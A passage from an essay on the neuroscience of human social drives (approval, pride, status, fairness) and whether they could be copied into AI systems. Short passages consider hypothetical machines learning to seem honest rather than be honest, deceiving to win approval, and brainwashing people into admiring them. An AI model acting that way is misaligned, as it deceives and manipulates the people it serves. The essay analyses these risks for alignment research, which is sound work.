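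Bloom can reply with the experience of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who found it exhausting to share the pain of suffering people but pleasant to feel warmth towards them. The formula doesn't predict this pleasure, because a friend's suffering always makes the reward negative. Byrnes could attribute the warmth to love or some other drive outside the circuit. The dopamine release in Hong's mice also suggests that comforting may be rewarding in itself. A machine with a drive to comfort would have less reason to look away from people in distress, but it might come to prefer a world where somebody always needed comforting.

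## Approval-seeking, pride and norm-following

Byrnes relies on the desire for approval to stop sympathy from overriding what people want. He used to think this desire needed a separate inborn drive, but in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he argues that the compassion/spite circuit produces it with no extra parts. In May 2026 he posted a new version, which he still calls a sketch.

### How compassion could become a wish to be liked

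The circuit responds to how pleased another person seems, and its output grows with the observer's arousal, which eye contact raises automatically. When Zoe turns and meets a woman's eyes, an inborn detector switches on the conspecific signal in the woman's brain, her arousal jumps, and the circuit responds to whatever Zoe seems to feel. If Zoe looks pleased, the woman gets a reward. Zoe is almost certainly thinking about the woman at that moment, so Zoe's pleasure usually has something to do with her. After many such moments, the woman wants Zoe to feel good about her in particular.

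The same thing happens when someone in sunglasses turns to face her, or walks up and says "hey". A voice through a wall or a person crossing the street also triggers her detectors, but those people may not know she exists, so their feelings can produce only ordinary sympathy or spite in her.

The circuit therefore doesn't need to identify what Zoe is thinking about, which it couldn't do from feelings alone. It relies on timing, which will sometimes cause errors. If Zoe glances up at the woman while laughing at a joke on her phone, the circuit may issue a reward that the woman did nothing to earn.

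Byrnes also uses timing to explain why some people care far more about being liked than about other people's welfare, although the same circuit produces both motives. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to a person at the edge of her vision or to a distant conversation, but reacts strongly when people look at her or speak to her. If nine in ten of her strong responses come at those moments, about nine in ten of her social rewards will depend on how people feel while thinking about her. She will develop a strong desire to be liked and comparatively little compassion.

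Another learner might have an arousal system that almost anything can set off. She responds to a stranger across the room and to voices next door, so she often gets rewards and punishments from the feelings of people who aren't thinking about her. But she finds eye contact overwhelming and avoids it, so she misses most of the experiences that teach Phoebe to want approval. She develops ordinary compassion and a weak desire to be liked. Byrnes suggests that this explains a common social pattern in autism.

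Brain imaging gives this suggestion little support so far. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders* reports that autistic people had a weaker response in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, while they waited for either money or a social reward, whereas Byrnes's explanation predicts that the response would be especially weak for approval. But a task in a scanner is very different from having someone look you in the eye, so the result is only weak evidence against his explanation.

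Researchers could test the idea more directly by measuring how much each volunteer's pupils widen when someone looks at the volunteer and when someone looks elsewhere. Pupils widen within about a second of a rise in arousal. If Byrnes is right, volunteers who react mainly to being looked at should care more about approval, relative to compassion. He makes a similar prediction about extraverts and thrill-seekers, who he thinks have low arousal, but says he hasn't checked it.

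Very low arousal would weaken both motives, because arousal multiplies everything the circuit produces. Byrnes thinks this is the underlying cause of sociopathy, and that it leaves hunger and most other drives at normal strength. It might also explain why the psychologist Martha Stout regards appeals for pity as a sign of sociopathy. Most people would presumably find it humiliating to be pitied, but someone who feels almost no Approval Reward can use pity to get what they want without feeling humiliated.

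### Whose approval people want

Byrnes originally thought that the more people admire someone, the more they want that person's approval. He now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the person, provided that person isn't an enemy, which would explain why a boss's praise can count for more than a neighbour's. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

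It is hard to choose between the two versions, because admiring someone also raises the stakes of meeting them. The later version is less attractive for a machine, because the machine would care most about the opinions of whoever could affect it most, whether or not they deserved its respect. Byrnes sees a human parallel in powerful people, who enjoy approval and can choose their company, so they surround themselves with flatterers. The flatterers in turn feel an unusually strong pull to please someone important.

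### From approval to credit, status and norms

People are likely to have strong feelings about someone who has just helped or harmed them. Approval Reward therefore makes people want credit and fear blame. At its best, this becomes a desire to help others with what they actually want, which Sympathy Reward doesn't provide. But Approval Reward also reinforces taking credit from colleagues, hiding bad news and pretending not to have noticed a problem.

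People can also feel good about someone they like or admire, even if that person hasn't done them a recent favour. Being liked or admired is rewarding too, so people seek status. Friends have opinions about how to live, so people learn to live in ways their friends would think well of. Byrnes calls this norm-following, although he includes the person who invents a fashion and hopes that friends will like it.

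Approval Reward doesn't determine which norms people follow, so even a perfect copy of it would not include a moral code. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore or openly defy forty-year-olds. Someone who rejects the norms of their town has usually adopted others, perhaps from a film character or a historical figure. Depending on whom a person admires, the same reward could lead them to become honest, ruthless or skilled at skateboarding. Members of a group can also come to care intensely about something mainly because the other members do.

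People can escape disapproval, much as they can escape the sight of suffering. Someone whose friends dislike their hobby can avoid the subject, persuade themselves that the friends don't mind, or find new friends who share it. They can also start to see their critics as unimportant or as enemies. Disapproval therefore restrains a person or machine less when they can choose their audience.

### Punishing people who break harmless norms

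Byrnes treats punishing norm-breakers as an extension of norm-following. If Carol's friends admire honesty, she wants them to associate her with honesty. She can do this by telling the truth in front of them and by criticising liars.

A reader objected that this could keep a custom of punishment going but couldn't start one. Carol gains approval for criticising a liar only if her friends take the criticism as a sign that she values honesty, and they will do so only if they already know that people tend to punish what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody could have learned this, so nobody would expect approval for punishing. When a violation hurts someone, sympathy for the victim could start the custom, but people also punish harmless violations, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

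Byrnes replied with a two-step account. In the first step, conflict arises for reasons unrelated to norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's arguments for sushi make Alice's evening worse, so Alice's friend-or-enemy setting for Beth moves towards "enemy", and Alice gets angry and may punish Beth. Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that people who are angry at someone usually dislike what that person is doing.

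In the second step, people use that knowledge. Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry with Ella for wearing skinny jeans, Doris will infer that Carol strongly favours baggy ones, as Carol expects. The thought of Doris's approval makes getting angry attractive to Carol. She may then work up real anger or just act angry.

The reply answers the objection as the reader put it, and the reader found it plausible. Its first step still depends on the friend-or-enemy setting, which Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail. The reply also raises a problem for designers who want to leave out spite. A machine with no enemies could skip the first step and still learn the second from people, who have already learned from their quarrels what anger means. It might then punish harmless behaviour just to please the people it admired.

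### Pride when nobody is watching

People can also trigger Approval Reward just by imagining that someone approves of them. The imagined reward is much weaker than a friend's visible delight, but it is immediate and takes no effort. Byrnes describes the result as an addiction that almost everyone has. He says he wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to how they look from the outside 10,000 times a day. This number is a guess, and people can't easily check it by introspection if, as he thinks, they rarely notice themselves doing it.

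Byrnes uses the word "pride" for the feeling that this habit produces. For example, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts on a pair at home. Byrnes reports that when someone important to him praises one of his essays, he has an urge to reread it at once. He thinks this is because he is faintly imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph.

Approval also affects which of a person's desires they regard as their own. Imagine a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire solitary walks and mock reading, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants to do, and complain that he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. If they admire learning and pity people who walk alone, he will blame his restlessness for keeping him from his books. He also uses willpower to support the desire he identifies with,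 and would strengthen that desire if a drug or therapy could do so.

Byrnes explains this through thoughts about oneself, such as picturing oneself as a person with an injured knee rather than just feeling the pain. People learn to connect a picture of themselves with how they look to others, so these thoughts tend to feel good when they involve socially admired behaviour. A desire that feels good in this kind of thought becomes part of the person's self-image, while one that feels good only in the moment seems like a temptation. Approval strongly influences the self-image, but non-social rewards can affect it too.

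Pride could therefore restrain behaviour that nobody else will see. Alice may be certain that Bob will never discover a lie and still feel that telling it would be bad. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the fear. The comparison supports only a short-term effect, and doesn't show whether pride would keep restraining a machine that nobody could punish.

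Alice's reluctance might also be just a fear of getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether this is true of himself. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. But he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and when he is confident he is right, he readily disagrees with people in public even if he knows it will lower their opinion of him. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct. He also describes himself as more neurotic than most people, so his experience is a reason to study the distinction but isn't evidence about people in general.

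### Two routes to a valued trait

If pride can attach to almost anything, designers need to know what makes it attach to honesty rather than to jeans. Byrnes describes two ways pride can become attached to something, which he regards as ends of a spectrum. He illustrates both with a man, Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He sees that they are pleased when he talks about it, or imagines that they would be. Approval Reward then makes him proud of knowing about wine. He might have become equally proud of knowing about cheese if they had admired that instead.

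On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts by loving the taste of wine. Byrnes proposes two ways this could turn into pride. In one, Bob meets a wine enthusiast, and his excitement about wine spreads to that person. He now admires someone who would think well of a connoisseur, so he begins to feel proud of being one.

The other way depends on people's tendency to attribute their own feelings to others. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch while he beats the boss in a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care whether the boy can do it, watches, says he still doesn't care, and walks off. The boy beams and thanks him. The boy apparently felt approval that Byrnes never gave, because beating the boss excited him and his brain linked that excitement to Byrnes. Bob might likewise feel that everyone is impressed by his knowledge of wine.

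Byrnes first described this tendency as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. He now leans towards explaining it as interference between thoughts, which can persist even in someone who knows better. The difference matters because a highly intelligent machine would soon correct a mistaken belief, and would lose any pride that depended on it. He says he is still quite uncertain which explanation is right.

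He expects the person-first route to teach a machine to seem honest more easily than to be honest. Suppose the machine wants the approval of a man called Hugh and gives him 100 answers, of which 70 are honest and welcome, 20 are honest but unwelcome, and 10 are false but convincing. Hugh approves of the 70 and the 10. All 80 answers that sound good to him earn his approval, but only 70 of the 90 honest answers do. The reward therefore favours sounding good over being honest, even though most of the approved answers were honest.

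The machine would probably also form the idea of seeming honest before the idea of being honest. Its cortex learns by predicting what happens next, and what Hugh does next depends on how an answer seems to him, not on whether it is true. Byrnes doubts that the machine would learn real honesty before it became capable of clever deception. Designers might hope for that order so that they could fix its motives in place once it was honest.

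Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route for honesty. Designers would give the machine an inborn dislike of confusion and an inborn pleasure in understanding. Any capable machine would want to avoid confusion anyway, because confusion gets in the way of its other goals. He hopes the pleasure would spread to its dealings with people, so that it took pride in being clear and truthful with them. He thinks this is how he came to be scrupulous about honesty.

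On this route, the machine's love of clarity doesn't by itself make it honest. A person can hate being confused and still be happy to confuse others, as a good poker player might. To become honest, the machine also has to attribute its love of clarity to its listeners, or come to admire people who share it. Byrnes admits that the plan looks convoluted and that he is fond of it partly because it resembles his own temperament. His argument against the person-first route is stronger than his argument for the alternative, because it relies only on the fact that people sometimes approve of things that are false.

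### People in scanners and people with an audience

Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain treats approval as a reward. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), 19 people gained money and, separately, a good reputation while having their brains scanned. Both activated overlapping areas of the striatum. In *For Love or Money* (2008), Saxe and Haushofer discussed this result and another from the same issue of *Neuron*, and noted that praise and status seem to share a reward signal with money.

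Larger analyses also found that anticipating social rewards and anticipating money activate many of the same brain areas. *Love is analogous to money in human brain* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 696 people awaiting social rewards and 2,060 awaiting money. Both groups showed activity in the ventral striatum and in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. *Mapping social reward and punishment processing in the human brain* (Martins, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 studies with 502 participants, who pressed a button quickly to earn a smiling face or praise. The areas active during anticipation largely matched those for money.

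The match isn't perfect. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* finds more activity in the insula for money and more in part of the orbitofrontal cortex for status. Drawing on nine studies, Martins and colleagues list the medial frontal cortex and amygdala among the areas involved when a social reward arrives, but not the striatum.

Izuma's laboratory in Japan, which ran the 2008 experiment, also tested whether an audience changes what people do. In *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009) asked people in a scanner to decide, for each of 78 real charities, whether to donate ¥500 (about $5) or keep it. One randomly chosen decision was carried out. Each person made all 78 decisions twice, once while two observers appeared to watch by video and once while the screen showed two empty chairs. The observers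 were recorded actors who kept their faces neutral.

The 23 people in the analysis gave to an average of 33.3 charities with observers and 31.3 without, a difference of about two decisions in 78. The observers affected decisions about charities that people considered moderately important, but made no detectable difference for those they rated very high or very low. When asked whether the observers had influenced their choices, 21 of 22 people said no.

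Before people chose to donate, the left ventral striatum was more active when they had an audience, as one would expect if they were looking forward to approval. Before they chose to keep the money, it tended to be more active without an audience, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers searched only the parts of the striatum that were active in the two conditions where they predicted the strongest responses, which made the predicted pattern easier to find. The behavioural effect is small, but it is better evidence than the scans.

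None of this shows that approval is an inborn reward. Money activates the same areas, and people aren't born wanting it. They learn to value it because of what it buys, and they could learn to value approval in the same way, since others feed, protect and help those they like. The striatum is also part of the learning subsystem, while Byrnes's circuit would consist of small groups of cells elsewhere. Scans with a resolution of about 3 millimetres can't tell those groups apart. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* says that researchers can't yet divide even the striatum by type of social reward.

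In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 human and animal studies that used the term "social reward" and found no agreed definition. They describe a dispute over whether such rewards are inborn or learned because they lead to food and shelter. They also found that human studies rely heavily on pictures, while animal studies use real encounters. The human evidence is therefore an especially weak test of Byrnes's account, which gives a special role to a person who is present and paying attention. *Brain bases of real time social interaction* mentions studies in which interacting with a human partner engaged reward regions but interacting with a computer did not, so the presence of a real person may matter a good deal.

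*Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* comes closer to separating approval from sympathy, because it compares responses to praise for oneself with responses to praise for others. The difference between the two responses predicted how much people used social media. This fits the idea that people balance the two motives differently, as Phoebe and the other learner do, but the result can't show whether an inborn circuit causes that variation.

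Byrnes argues that approval is directly rewarding. Allies are useful, and a perfect planner would seek approval exactly when it was useful. But people are not perfect planners, especially when young. People who can't feel pain are often careless with their bodies, even though they know that injuries will harm them later. Similarly, a child who valued approval only as a means to an end might often neglect it, so finding approval rewarding in itself would have been an evolutionary advantage. The argument makes an inborn reward plausible but doesn't rule out a learned one.

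### Status as the master motive

Some writers think status is central to approval-seeking, pride and norm-following. The biologist Robert Trivers, in *The Folly of Fools* (2011), argues that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), apply a similar idea to everyday life, arguing that much of what people do for charity, education or medicine is partly for show. In the strongest version of this view, people generally do whatever will raise their future prestige, while sincerely believing they have other reasons.

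The donors in Japan fit this theory well, because an audience made them more generous and nearly all of them denied that it had. They also expected to do other tasks with the observers afterwards, so a good impression might have been useful. But people don't need an instinct for self-deception to overlook a change in two decisions out of 78. Byrnes thinks such an instinct is implausible as neuroscience. In his account, self-image leans towards what others admire because thoughts about oneself pick up the value of other people's approval, and no mechanism has to hide the real motive.

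Byrnes also disagrees with the status theory about what people want. When he brings Zoe good news, the theory implies that he looks forward to her thinking more highly of him later. Byrnes thinks that her pleasure is the reward and any gain in status is incidental. He calls this a minor dispute, since both theories predict roughly the same human behaviour. The predictions could differ when the person receiving the news is a stranger who is about to get off the train. Someone who planned only for future prestige would have no reason to care about the stranger's reaction. Defenders of the status theory could reply that the instinct evolved in small groups, where people nearly always met again.

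The dispute is more serious for a machine. Byrnes fears that a very powerful system that aimed to maximise human admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. He thinks Approval Reward would produce some desires of this kind, along with a less calculating pride in acting well. Designers would need to know which would dominate, and human behaviour is a poor guide because people rarely have the power to brainwash others into admiring them.

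Status can also come from fear. Dual strategies theory, an account of human rank, distinguishes prestige, where people defer to someone they like or admire, from dominance, where they defer to someone who could hurt them. Byrnes explains prestige through Approval Reward but proposes a separate "drive to feel feared" for dominance. The circuit for this drive would resemble the one for compassion but respond to signs of fear or submission, such as a rat rolling onto its back. An animal with this drive would find others' submission rewarding and get first access to food and mates without having to fight.

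He has found a fault in the design. If a bully threatens two friends and one gives in, the circuit would reward the other friend for seeing a frightened face. He suggests that the circuit might switch off whenever the person is also afraid. Nobody has identified such a circuit in people, but if dominance does have its own drive, designers could leave that drive out and keep the wish for approval.

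## Whether fairness is a drive that can be copied

Byrnes explains both compassion and the desire for approval with one circuit, so fairness may not need its own. People might share equally because they feel sorry for whoever gets less, because they want others to think well of them, or because everyone they know does it. Envy might explain why they object to getting less than others. If these motives fully explain fairness, engineers have no separate fairness drive to copy, and a machine with the other drives would have to learn fairness from people. If fairness has its own inborn circuit, a machine without it might be kind and eager for approval but see nothing wrong with giving everything to its favourite person.

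### A game and a formula

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even the smallest offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer only that.

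Real players rarely behave this way. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) combined nine sets of results covering 875 offers, of which 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money and only 3.8% were below 20%. Even when Indonesian players divided a sum worth three months' income, 57% of offers were between 40% and 50%. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students refuse an offer of 20% about half the time.

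Fehr and Schmidt explain these choices by inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some money for a more equal outcome. For two players, their formula is:

value = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other player, and β how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone ahead with a β of 0.5 would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead.

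Suppose a proposer with 10 coins offers 2 and keeps 8. The responder would be 6 coins behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0, so the responder refuses if α is greater than one third. The same calculation gives a threshold for other offers.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Value of accepting | Responder refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 − 8α | α is above 1/8 |
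| 2 | 8 | 2 − 6α | α is above 1/3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 − 4α | α is above 3/4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 − 2α | α is above 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | never |

A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half because they prefer to share. One with a lower β offers as little as they think the responder will accept, which is 4 coins if the responder has an α of 2. A generous offer may therefore be only a precaution against refusal. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, the most common offer among students typically falls from half to nothing. The average offer is still usually 20% to 30% of the total, so fear of refusal doesn't explain all of the generosity.

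The formula also explains why the same people can seem fair in one setting and selfish in another. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. The responder was getting practically all the money within about five or six rounds in each of four countries. The formula predicts this result however much the players dislike inequality, because no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome. A proposer who bids low loses the deal and still ends up behind. A machine with a strong aversion to inequality might likewise behave just like a selfish one in a competitive market.

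### Why the formula isn't a circuit

The formula predicts many choices with only two numbers, but other mechanisms can produce the same choices. For example, a responder might not care about equality but enjoy seeing the proposer lose money, valuing each coin the proposer loses at a third of a coin. Refusing 2 coins out of 10 costs this responder 2, but the proposer's loss of 8 is worth about 2.7 to the responder, so the responder refuses. Refusing 3 coins costs 3 and is worth only about 2.3, so the responder accepts. A responder with an α of 0.5 would make the same choice for every offer in the table.

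Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit could supply this pleasure if a stingy offer shifted the friend-or-enemy setting towards "enemy". Sympathy for the poorer player could likewise produce the behaviour that β measures. An engineer who measured α and β perfectly would still not know whether to copy a fairness circuit or the circuit for compassion and spite.

Responders also react to things that the formula leaves out. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* lists how much power they feel they have, whether the money was earned, whether they have a better option elsewhere and how attractive they find the proposer. The formula can account for these only if the same person has a different α in each situation. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the proposer's intentions matter too, but chose not to model them explicitly, partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

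An inborn version of the formula would also face the symbol grounding problem, because it would need a measure of how much each person has. On Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem can detect feelings but not how many coins someone else has. It could at most compare how pleased the other person seems with how pleased one feels. Experimenters could test this by showing responders a proposer who looks miserable about keeping 8 coins out of 10. If responders became more willing to accept the offer, they would be reacting to more than the difference in money, although ordinary sympathy could also explain the change.

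### Getting less and getting more

Children's choices suggest that α and β have different origins. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat across from each other, and an experimenter set out food treats for both. One child could accept the division or refuse it, in which case neither child got anything. All pairs saw some equal divisions. For some pairs, the unequal divisions gave the deciding child 1 treat and the other child 4, and for the rest these amounts were reversed. The researchers counted it as inequity aversion if children refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

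In all seven societies, children came to refuse getting less than a peer, by the age of 4 to 6 in Canada and the United States but only by 10 in the Mexican villages. Refusing to get more varied most between societies. Children did so in only three, Canada, the United States and Uganda, and they began several years later than they began refusing to get less. A child who refuses to get more gives up 4 treats to avoid having more than a peer, which is closer to what most people would want from a fair machine, although the peer loses a treat as well.

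Refusing a smaller share may have little to do with fairness, since it also deprives the other child of 4 treats. Blake and colleagues suggest that children may be applying a rule about equal shares that they first notice when they get less, or may be protecting their status against a competitor. Children in Mexico started refusing later, which fits the status explanation if, as the researchers speculate, children in those close-knit Maya villages compete less.

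Frustration may also contribute to children's refusals of a smaller share. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that children refuse a smaller share more often when another child would get the larger one, but sometimes also refuse it when nobody else would gain or lose. These children may just be annoyed at getting less than was available.

Children who refuse a larger share can't be acting from frustration, so a learned norm or a concern for reputation is more likely. Blake and colleagues note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have passed on a norm of equality. They don't consider this established and suggest testing Ugandan communities with similar customs but different schools. They also caution that children elsewhere might begin refusing larger shares as teenagers or adults.

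The age at which children start refusing to get more than others also depends on the test. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues put this age at about 8 in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013), but Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues found in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (2023) that Finnish 5-year-olds would throw an item away rather than keep it for themselves. Even 5-year-olds have had plenty of time to learn about sharing.

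Studies of babies are better evidence for something inborn. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites research suggesting that infants as young as four months expect people to divide things equally. But a drive in Byrnes's sense has to produce reward or punishment, and a baby could be surprised by an unequal division without finding it unpleasant.

Adults also differ between societies. Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum games and similar experiments in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, nomadic herders and slash-and-burn farmers. Players were anonymous to each other and played for substantial sums of money. Pure self-interest did not predict how people behaved in any of the societies, but behaviour varied much more between these societies than it does between groups of students.

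How much people traded in markets and how much everyday life rewarded cooperation explained a substantial part of this variation between societies. People tended to be more generous or cooperative in the games when their society ranked higher on these two measures. A person's sex, age or wealth did not consistently predict their choices. In many places, people seemed to play the games as they would handle a similar situation in everyday life.

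These results are hard to explain with an inborn circuit that fixes α and β for the whole species. They fit an inborn dislike of unequal treatment that relies on local custom to define an equal share. They fit Approval Reward and norm-following equally well, since someone who wants approval will learn whatever sharing rule their neighbours admire. Anonymous play doesn't rule out this second explanation, because on Byrnes's account people can take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching.

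### Monkeys and unequal pay

If other animals also objected to unequal treatment, the case for an inborn circuit would be stronger, and researchers could look for the circuit in those animals' brains. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published an experiment with five female capuchin monkeys. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes how two monkeys in adjacent cages each swapped a token for food. When both were offered cucumber, they usually made the exchange. When one was given a grape, which capuchins prefer, the other often refused to hand over her token or rejected her cucumber.

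The monkey may have objected because her neighbour got something better, or because she had seen a grape and was disappointed to get cucumber. Experimenters can separate these explanations by showing a monkey the better food without giving it to another monkey, for instance by putting it in an empty cage. If monkeys care what their neighbour gets, they should refuse more often when the neighbour gets the grape than when no monkey does.

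Later experiments conflict. One with 13 capuchins found inequity aversion, but two others, with seven and six, did not. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, therefore obtained the original data from 23 studies and analysed them together, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species.

Animals refused food slightly more often when a partner got a better deal, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing better food had a clearer effect, raising the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.7, whether or not a partner received it. The most direct comparison included only trials in which the animals saw better food. In those trials, they refused about equally often on average whether or not a partner got a better deal, although the data can't exclude a modest effect in either direction.

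This is strong evidence against a large, general aversion to inequality in this kind of experiment, but weaker evidence about any one species, because the direct comparison included only 30 capuchins. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out studies of dogs, which often report inequity aversion, because they use a different measure. One of the 23 studies, *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023), found that a partner's presence affects refusals, but also suggests that disappointment with the human experimenter contributes to them. A later experiment, *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, did find inequity aversion.

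In comparable experiments, people do react to what a partner gets, beyond any disappointment. Humans may therefore have evolved an aversion to inequality after their ancestors split from those of other apes, or they may learn it. Either possibility would make a fairness circuit hard to find. Researchers traced the circuits for parenting and attack by switching cells on and off in mice, but have no established animal version of fairness to study the same way.

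### Twins and brain scans

Twin studies suggest that genes affect how people respond to unfair offers. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people, so if identical twins make more similar choices than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute. In 2007, Wallace and colleagues had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports 324 pairs and stakes of roughly $15. The researchers estimated that genes explained more than 40% of the variation in refusals, while growing up in the same home explained very little.

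Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, measured both the share people initially expect and how quickly they adjust that expectation to the offers they receive. They recruited twins in Beijing and analysed the choices of 93 pairs. Each twin responded to 48 offers, half supposedly from people and half from a computer. Genes explained about 41% of the variation in initial expectations and 36% of the variation in learning speed. Both estimates were imprecise because the sample was small, and the plausible range for learning speed was 13% to 55%.

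The twins refused offers from people more often than the same offers from the computer. As the game went on, they also became more willing to accept people's offers, but not the computer's. The formula can explain the extra refusals, because no other person gets ahead when a computer makes the offer. But it contains no learning, so Jin and colleagues had to add a standard that shifts with experience to explain the change over time.

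Neither study shows that fairness has its own inborn circuit. Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people, not a trait that people share. Genes give almost everyone five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number could be low because most differences among adults could come from accidents. Genes that make people quick-tempered would make refusals heritable even if those genes had nothing to do with fairness. *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), a post about the Swedish study, quotes Wallace and colleagues' caution that heritability gives no direct evidence of how the behaviour evolved.

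Brain scans don't show a circuit specific to fairness. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* reports that fair offers produce more activity than unfair ones in the ventral striatum and other reward areas, which also respond to money and praise. It adds that people refuse fewer unfair offers when magnetic or electrical stimulation disrupts part of the right prefrontal cortex. Refusing an unfair offer may therefore take effort to resist the money, as one would expect if people were following a learned rule.

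*Limbic Justice* points to a faster reaction. Unfair offers produced more activity in the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex in 18 people who took a placebo than in 18 who took the sedative oxazepam. But oxazepam reduces anxiety generally, so the difference might reflect alarm or anger at any bad treatment. Both studies are compatible with an inborn reaction to bad treatment that isn't specific to fairness, combined with a learned standard for what counts as bad treatment.

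### Fairness in artificial agents

Programmers can give an artificial agent the formula without first finding a fairness circuit. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes and colleagues added the formula to the rewards of reinforcement-learning agents. The agents played two games in which selfish behaviour paid off immediately but harmed the group later. In one, the group could do well only if somebody spent time cleaning up waste. The other resembled a shared pasture that everyone is tempted to overuse.

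Agents that disliked being ahead, the β part of the formula, cooperated better than ordinary learning agents in both games. In groups of five, two agents consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large return. Dislike of being ahead produced cooperation without punishment, but only if enough members of the group had it. Even a few agents that disliked being behind, the α part, could produce cooperation, because they punished selfish agents at the time of the offence. They were especially effective at preventing overuse of a shared resource.

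The benefit of β disappeared when the researchers delayed the extra reward signal. Ordinary agents struggle to connect a selfish act with harm that comes much later, and the formula gave them an immediate penalty. It therefore helped partly by making a learning problem easier. That is a useful function for a drive, but it doesn't show that human fairness evolved for the same reason.

The games also avoid the hardest part of the problem, because the program keeps score and can supply every agent's payoff. Designers of a machine that operates among people would have to decide whom it compares itself with and what counts as having more. They would probably want to leave out α, since a machine that disliked being behind might resent people for having things it lacks. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that someone with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make a richer person $1.25 poorer. But α also allowed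 a few agents to keep a group cooperating, so leaving it out would remove a motive to restrain cheats.

Even with suitable values, the formula would not make a machine fair between other people, because it counts only the gaps between the machine and each person. Suppose a machine that keeps nothing for itself must divide 10 coins between Ann and Ben. With three parties, the formula averages the machine's two gaps. If Ann gets all 10, the gaps are 10 and 0, and if each gets 5, both gaps are 5. The average is 5 in both cases, so the machine has no reason to prefer the equal division. If α is above zero, it would rather give Ann and Ben nothing. The machine would prefer equal shares only if its designers added a rule about fairness between others or it learned one from people.

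## What neuroscience has mapped and what is missing

Engineers can program the formula for inequity aversion because it specifies exactly what to compute. To copy a drive from the human brain, they would need an equally exact description of the circuit that produces it, and nobody has found that circuit yet.

A usable description would identify the cells involved, so that researchers could find them in another brain. It would list where those cells get their inputs and send their outputs, and give the rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as the multiplication in the illustrative formula for compassion and spite. If an input is learned, engineers need to know what signal trains it, because the finished connections differ from person to person and only the training process can be copied. They also need to know how strong each part is and how much that strength varies between people. A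 machine with a compassion circuit at a tenth of its usual strength might notice suffering and do nothing about it.

Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a fairly complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode, a program written for people to read. He argues that the brain's inborn circuits can't be endlessly complicated, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them and build the rest of the body too. This limit is loose, since the body uses the same genes in many combinations, but it suggests that the description would be short enough for people to check if they could obtain it.

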